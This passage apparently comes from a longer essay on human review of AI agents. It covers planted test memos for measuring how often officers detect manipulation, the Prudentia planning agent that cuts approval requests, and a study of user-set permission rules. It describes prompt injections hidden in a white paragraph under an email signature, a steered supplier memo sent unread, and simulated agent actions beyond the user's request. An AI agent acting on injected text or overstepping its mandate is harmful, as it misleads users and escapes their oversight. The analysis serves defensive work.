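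Measuring one officer's hit rate precisely takes a long time. An officer who catches 12 of 20 test drafts has a measured hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the officer reads ten memos a week and one in 20 is a test, collecting those 20 results takes 40 weeks. Pooling results across a department is much faster. Anthropic's experiment did this, with one planted command per person, so it measured the group's rate precisely but revealed little about any individual tester.

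The hit rate also applies only to the kinds of manipulation the company plants. Altered prices are easy to make and score, but a memo that gives reliability too much weight is harder to make and score because the officer might reasonably agree with it. If a company planted only wrong prices, its reviewers could learn to check every number without ever questioning the argument.

Test drafts also make manipulation less rare, so officers who regularly see them will probably detect manipulation better than officers elsewhere. That helps while the tests continue, but if they stop, the last measured detection rate will soon be too high. There is also a small risk that someone acts on a test memo, so the system has to block these memos reliably after approval.

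### Fewer approvals, each better examined

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a decision with linked evidence took about twice as long as one with a short description. A company could make up the time by asking people for half as many approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, proposes a way to measure how far approvals can be reduced.

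They set rules for which actions may depend on which data. An action that satisfies the rules goes ahead, and any other needs a person's approval. They measure the human-in-the-loop load, which is the number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. They also measure the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals. When that number is zero, this share shows how much the agent can do safely without asking.

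Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. On the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for a basic agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES, an earlier secure agent, needed 36.8. The two completed a similar share of tasks (73.2% and 75.7%, respectively).

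Part of the saving comes from approving a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once and then do all ten. This shifts the user's attention from the agent's output to the text the agent was given. That could be an improvement for the purchasing officer, provided the system showed the full text, including the white paragraph under the signature. The NeurIPS reviewers who found hidden instructions also found them in the source. But one careless endorsement would allow everything that followed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any action caused by an injection, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

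People don't necessarily review an agent's actions more carefully when they are asked to approve fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some were asked to approve each action. Others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

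The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20.1 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had personally approved 133. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests caused the extra approvals. But it is evidence against the hope that people will use the time they save to examine each request more closely.

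Microsoft's measure also shares a gap with other defenses that check only actions. Prudentia could count the steered supplier memo as a task it had completed safely without asking, and the memo would go out without anyone having read it.
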